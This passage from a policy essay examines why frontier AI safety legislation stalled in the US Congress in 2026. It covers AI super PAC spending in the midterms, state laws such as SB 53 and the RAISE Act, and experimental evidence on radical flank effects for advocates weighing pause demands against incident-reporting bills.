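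In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a pressing problem and several finished proposals, but it lacked the political conditions to pass one. The voluntary standards that Trump and the AI companies agreed to that month may have further reduced the pressure to legislate, since officials could present them as a response. The September agreement was acceptable to most camps, which helps explain why it came first. If it also made a binding law less urgent, advocates of consensus goals should count that as a drawback.

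### Election money and the midterm result

Industry spending might explain some of the caution in Congress. AI super PACs, including the rivals Leading the Future and Public First, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Their largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores, who wrote an AI law, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Legislators considering similar bills could still take the loss as a warning, since few candidates can count on $15 million from a friendly committee.

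The general election went worse for the AI industry. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Cryptocurrency companies, whose political committees use similar tactics, also did badly. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called.

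These losses show at least that heavy spending could not overcome the Democratic wave. Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones across the primaries and the general election. As White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, such networks get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and losses like these reduce that fear. Before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI committees were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

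The Democratic victory changes who controls committees and the agenda from January 2027, though Trump can still veto bills. Representative Ted Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. But the election gave Congress no clear mandate on frontier AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger over data centres, and a voter worried about electricity bills may have no view on evaluating frontier models.

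### What had become law by December 2026

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety by early December. Three states had.

| Measure | First public version | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Before June 2026 | Signed in July 2026 |
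| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | September 2025 | Not law |
| Obernolte–Trahan Frontier Act | Draft in June 2026 | Not law |
| Senate duty of care with preemption | Press reports in September 2026 | Not law; talks stalled in September |
| Sanders–Casar superintelligence ban | September 2026 | Not law |

None of the three state laws creates a capacity to pause AI development, makes developers strictly liable, requires verification in chips or provides for international inspection. Among federal measures, the China hawks' Chip Security Act came closest to passing.

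### What the record can show about causes

All three states passed their laws before the Hugging Face attack, and none of the federal safety bills that gained attention afterwards became law. Modest laws could therefore pass without a frightening incident, and such an incident was not enough to get more ambitious ones passed. But the three states also had Democratic governors and legislatures, while a federal bill needed 60 Senate votes and the signature of a president who had called the danger a hoax, so an Illinois-style audit law might have failed at the federal level too.

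The two California bills had the same sponsor and went to the same governor. No major AI disaster occurred between them, so a sudden scare does not explain why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. The second bill's weaker text is the most likely reason, since it also reduced the opposition. But the experts' report, another year of AI progress and the attempt in Washington to override state laws also came between the two decisions. Two decisions are too few to determine how much each factor contributed, or whether the shutdown requirement alone would have caused a second veto.

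Causes are even harder to separate in September 2026, when the employees' warnings, the company heads' appeals and the Senate talks all fell within about two weeks, with an election approaching. Some of the warnings were also advocacy, and the July attack had made them easier to believe. Legislators had drafted some of the bills before the attack, so it can't have prompted those bills, though it probably helped their sponsors get attention. Researchers could learn more by comparing when individual legislators signed on to each bill, especially legislators in safe seats, who had less reason to respond to the election.

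The failure in September is also weak evidence about the value of preparation. In the earlier worked example, a finished draft raised the chance of passing a pause law by an extra 3 percentage points after a warning. A single crisis would usually not reveal an effect that small, because the outcome would nearly always be the same with or without the draft. Estimating it would take several crises. The September failure is better evidence that, in the warning scenario, the danger can alarm senators of both parties and company heads without persuading the president to sign anything.

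## Experiments and advocates' experience with bold demands

Campaigning for a pause law could make incident reporting harder to pass. In the earlier gain calculation, the pause bill stopped being the better use of effort once it reduced incident reporting's chance of passing by about 4.8 percentage points. Nobody has measured such a loss for an AI bill, but social scientists have studied a similar effect. The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals. It is positive if radicals make moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they make the whole movement look extreme.

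### Radical tactics and radical agendas

A group can be radical in its demands or in its tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the two separately in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using online experiments on animal rights (1,116 people) and climate (1,656 people).

In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. In some versions it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and in others it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Depending on the version, its members either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, which lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations, and rated their support for the moderate group.

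| What participants had read about the other group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate climate group from 69.3 to 73.2, and for the moderate animal rights group from 5.01 to 5.25. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A radical agenda made almost no difference. Across both kinds of tactics, support for the moderate climate group averaged 71.0 when the other group's agenda was moderate and 71.5 when it was radical. Given the sample size, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3.

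Most AI campaigners combine a radical agenda with moderate tactics. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development, forbids its members to break the law. These results suggest that its demands would neither help nor hurt a moderate AI group much, but would make PauseAI itself less popular. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53 out of 7, about twice the loss that radical tactics caused.

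Simpson and colleagues note that their design may favour positive effects, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast. A movement's opponents also often try to persuade people that such groups are really one, and nobody did this in the experiment.

### Real protests and mixed results

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing gantries over the M25 motorway around London to stop traffic. YouGov surveyed 1,415 adults just before the protests and again in the two weeks afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

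The survey had no control group, and the COP27 climate summit began the same week, so the researchers checked whether the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most had also become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. They had, but this link explains only about a third of the 0.06-point rise in support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support, which gives about 0.02 points. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies, and if anything was associated with slightly less.

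Funders can make such results sound larger. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes a rise in support for Friends of the Earth from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, but according to Social Change Lab, those figures come from a single question about the group's goals. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in reporting a larger effect.

A larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, showed each of 8,001 French citizens either no protest or one of four, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate group. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

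Other researchers have found less harm to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults in which disruptive tactics damaged the activists' image but not support for climate action. In a survey experiment, Philippe Joly found that people disliked obstruction but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compared 2,573 people who had read a real news article about a disruptive protest with 649 who had read none. Those who had read an article were more likely to treat the environment as an important issue.

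The audience's politics may explain some of the disagreement. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the 30 days after heavier coverage of the radical group Last Generation, commenters at left-leaning outlets became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future, while commenters at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Neither change lasted. Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats, but their participants had never heard of the groups. The German result deserves some weight from advocates who need Republican senators, because those senators' voters will mostly hear about a pause campaign from hostile commentators.

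### From motorways to a senator's office

These studies measure how the public feels about a group after a protest, but the Washington group needs to know whether a senator who has heard a request for a pause law will be less willing to support incident reporting. Unlike the participants in these experiments, a senator votes on bills, has staff who remember earlier meetings, hears from opposing lobbyists, and can ask who funds each group.

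Opponents can also use a radical group to attack a politician, whatever the public thinks of the group's demands. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, studied the group's whole three-year campaign against new oil and gas licences in the North Sea and found no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or the licences. But in 2023 the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" while defending new licences. Labour still kept its policy of refusing them, won the next election and carried it out. Nobody can tell whether Labour would have acted differently without the protests.

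The same study found that the public had largely misunderstood the demand. In a small survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could accurately say that it opposed new fossil fuel production. Others thought it wanted to stop all fossil fuel use immediately. Voters and legislators could easily make the same mistake about a bill that creates the capacity to pause AI, and think it would stop AI immediately.

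Association can hurt even a peaceful group. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warned that a popular campaign would link reasonable AI safety organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a 2026 attack whose suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. An organisation open to anyone who shares its goal can't control what every participant does, and opponents can cite a participant's actions without mentioning that the organisation condemned them.

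### Which AI messages move the public

The AI studies from 2025 and 2026 test messages about harm but do not show how one group's demands affect another's. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., November 2025), which advocacy groups co-wrote, reported a test with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children made people most willing to act, and messages about existential risk made them least willing.

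Social Change Lab got a similar result in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports the trial's scores on an index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses and 14 for human extinction. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some actual behaviour.

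Extinction may therefore be a poor subject for a mass petition, but neither study tested the subject on legislators, who may respond to different arguments. Talking about extinction also doesn't seem to distract people from other problems. The essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 American and British participants, in which reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

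### Small wins or full candour

AI advocates were arguing about bold demands well before most of this research on AI messages appeared. Trevor Levin, who has worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks many advocates rely too heavily on the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as acceptable. They hope an extreme proposal will widen the window, but Levin expects it to discredit both its supporters and their allies, because busy policymakers judge most proposals by how credible the people behind them seem.

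One of his examples is a 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who wanted governments to be willing to destroy data centres that broke an international ban. The article apparently produced both kinds of flank effect. Levin regularly hears "bombing data centres" cited as an extreme idea, sometimes in a way that seems to make a milder proposal look more reasonable, and sometimes as proof that those who fear AI want to do crazy things.

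Levin prefers small wins that do some good and make the next request smaller. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on frontier models, which gave a federal office both the authority to collect the information and staff who knew how to use it. Expanding that office would be easier than creating one. Levin accepts that a 2 percent chance of an adequate policy might be the better choice if there is no time to build on small wins, but he thinks even five years is enough.

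The best reply is that small wins can be lost. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, which made the next request larger again. A state law such as California's SB 53 is harder to remove, but Congress could still preempt it. Akash Wasil, another AI policy specialist, also doubts that radical ideas annoy officials. He asked 20 to 40 policymakers what made meetings a waste of time, and none mentioned radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who did not understand why their proposal couldn't happen quickly. These answers are useful evidence about how to behave in meetings, but officials might hesitate to tell Wasil, who advocates strong AI rules, that his own ideas were the problem.

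Nate Soares of MIRI thinks advocates lose more by softening what they say. In his view, someone who fears that superintelligence will kill everyone but talks to officials only about AI-designed bioweapons wastes the meeting and confuses the listener. That person also loses credibility, he argues, when they return later to say that everybody is likely to die. Soares says he has found officials surprisingly receptive to blunt warnings since 2023. He said this in 2025 while promoting a book on superintelligence, so he had a reason to encourage the conversation.

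Soares would have written California's SB 1047 to focus explicitly on extinction. He recalls thinking that this would make it less likely to pass but better for public debate, because the actual bill implied that annual safety reports could largely solve the problem. One critic replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked which opponents it would have won over. The critic also thought officials had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. These are good objections about passing bills, and Soares partly accepts them, but they are weaker against his point about what legislators learn from a bill's text.

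In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI company Conjecture, accused some people in AI safety of lying because they privately wanted to stop AI progress but publicly supported milder company policies. They argued that this silence made it harder for everyone else to speak openly. When Leahy and Alfour called for a halt, people told them that most of the field disagreed, and AI companies used the milder proposals against them.

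A reader replied that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another reader suggested that many of the silent people might not want a halt. Both replies seem right, but the first applies only to advocates who are open about what they want. Malo Bourgon met that condition when he signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, since MIRI had never hidden that it wanted a halt.

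### Is information the bottleneck?

This argument stems from a disagreement about why governments have not acted. Plain speaking should help if officials don't understand the danger, but another briefing will achieve little if they understand it and would lose votes, donors or party support by acting.

In a July 2026 essay, the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, argued for informing policymakers about AI risk. He wrote that at least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums had never had a conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, only about 7 percent raised loss of control and fewer than 1 percent mentioned extinction or anything similar. For another consultation, around ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on AI, wrote a joint submission that named no risks because they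 wanted officials to keep reading. CeSIA refused to sign it and sent its own.

The author does not expect a single meeting to fix this. The essay cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters, one of the best persuasion methods tested, moved attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. The author therefore wants officials to hear the same warning repeatedly from separate groups, and asks funders to stop rejecting work on the grounds that somebody else already covers the institution. The author runs a group that would receive such money and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

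ControlAI, a campaign group that warns lawmakers directly about extinction, has had the most concrete success. The *Extinction risk* essay reports that the group's team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. In Canada, one ControlAI employee assembled a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed a statement, and parliamentary hearings followed. Bold language evidently doesn't stop legislators from listening. But signing a statement is easy, nobody has published a comparison with similar legislators who got a milder briefing, and Britain still has no AI safety law.

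The CeSIA essay also counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed superhuman AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Only about three had sponsored major legislation. Later that month, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill. The attack may have influenced them more than any briefing, or briefings may have prepared them to respond to it. The count has no comparison group, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

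Holly Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), makes a similar case from her own experience demanding a pause. When she started PauseAI's American branch, AI safety experts told her that a pause was politically impossible. Three years later, former senator Mitt Romney called extinction risk from AI the country's most urgent priority, and the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's best models. But AI systems also improved enormously in those years, and Elmore offers no evidence that PauseAI caused the department's order.

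PauseAI's experience supports the view that incentives matter more than information. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. The failure of the Senate talks in September 2026 also fits this view. The senators involved knew about the danger by then, but the White House, the House leadership and a lack of time stood in their way. Lack of information seems to be the main obstacle for officials who have never considered the subject, but much less of an obstacle for the camps that have studied these bills and oppose them.

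### Policies that nobody has adopted

Some measures fail before anyone opposes them. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. About 73 researchers would have to become advocates to make the numbers equal. The estimate is Green-Lowe's own, and his group had struggled to find funding.

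Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into a usable text and shown to the people who could adopt it. One was strict liability, and he wanted advocates to write a version of it for each of the 50 states and bring test cases before judges. Another was compulsory insurance, although his own group had never worked out how much coverage a developer should carry. He also listed the monitoring of large computing clusters, for which he could find no firm cost estimates.

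Several of the neglected goals would probably face little opposition. Lawyers proposed in 2021 that the Justice Department promise not to prosecute AI companies for discussing safety standards with one another. When Green-Lowe wrote, nobody had drafted the letter making that promise or written a detailed plan for an AI crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing. A group could therefore find neglected work without choosing a contested goal. Two of the contested subjects have since found sponsors. Representative Trahan has a draft on liability, and the defence bill includes chip location checks.

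Drafting a bill can also reveal problems that a research paper misses. When Green-Lowe's group wrote its model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new AI safety office. The group had considered the government's standards institute, but the institute's employees said they did not want to enforce anything. The bill therefore needed a new office in the Commerce Department. The group learned this through conversations that offended nobody, which supports the earlier assumption that preparation uses little political capital.

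### How much damage to expect

The best direct evidence on bold demands is the agenda comparison by Simpson and colleagues, which suggests that such demands are unlikely to do much damage to the public standing of a separate, moderate group. But its results can't be converted into a bill's chance of passing. A 2-point loss in public support might not hurt a bill at all if no senator noticed, or might hurt it a great deal if it gave one wavering senator an excuse to oppose it.

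Bold demands could do damage among legislators in several ways that the experiments leave out. Opponents could tie the moderate bill to the bold one, as Shapps did with Labour and Just Stop Oil. A bold bill could also give donors a reason to organise, as SB 1047 may have done. Both of these effects depend on how opponents react. The two requests could also have to share a half-hour meeting, which is certain if one group makes both.

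An advocate could reasonably plan for anything from no damage to 5 points, and has little basis for choosing a figure in between. In the worked example, pause readiness with preparation would have a gain of 1.05 at 2 points of damage, compared with 0.82 for incident reporting. At 5 points, incident reporting would be slightly ahead. Testimony from Levin, Soares and Wasil doesn't narrow the range much, since each describes the conversations they happened to have.

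### Different demands from different groups

Whittlestone thinks a single organisation is unlikely to manage all three of her remedies for official indifference, but that several could if they coordinated. One could argue that the risks are important, another could help governments prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (which governments might want to do for their own reasons), and a third could draft rules for a more worried government.

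The flank studies somewhat support the earlier idea of leaving the pause bill to a separate organisation, because every positive effect they found involved groups that people could tell apart.

However, separation mostly helps the moderate demand. In the experiments, the moderate group gained because the other group looked extreme, and the other group lost support. Leahy and Alfour complained of this in 2023. By their account, Anthropic's chief executive had used the idea of a company safety policy to frame a moratorium as extreme, and ARC, a nonprofit research group, had called its own version of such a policy a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. An organisation that wants pause readiness should agree to be the extreme example that helps incident reporting pass only if it values incident reporting enough to accept losing support itself. It might prefer to let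 groups that demand an immediate halt take that role, so that the capacity to pause looks moderate by comparison, although the near-zero effect of radical agendas suggests this would not help much.

CeSIA's head recommends almost the reverse in an essay urging safety groups to unite behind a shared demand. Industry lobbyists, CeSIA's head argues, are effective partly because they all want less regulation, while safety groups make scattered requests. The essay's model is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to demand a ban and won the Nobel Peace Prize. The campaign got its treaty, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it, which shows that a shared demand can put a subject on the agenda without persuading the governments that matter most.

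Narrower campaigns suggest that a demand also needs a recipient who can grant it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) catalogues protests against AI systems and their results. After more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a military AI contract in 2018, the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Google needed these employees and could drop the contract on its own. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked AI developers in general for a pause. It started a wide debate about regulation, but no pause followed. Any developer that paused alone would have lost ground to the others.

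Advocates could measure the damage to moderate bills with a field experiment in state legislatures. One organisation would brief a randomly chosen half of the offices about a pause law, and another would later ask all of them to co-sponsor an incident-reporting bill. If the briefing cut the share of offices that agreed from 10% to 5%, about 430 offices in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference.
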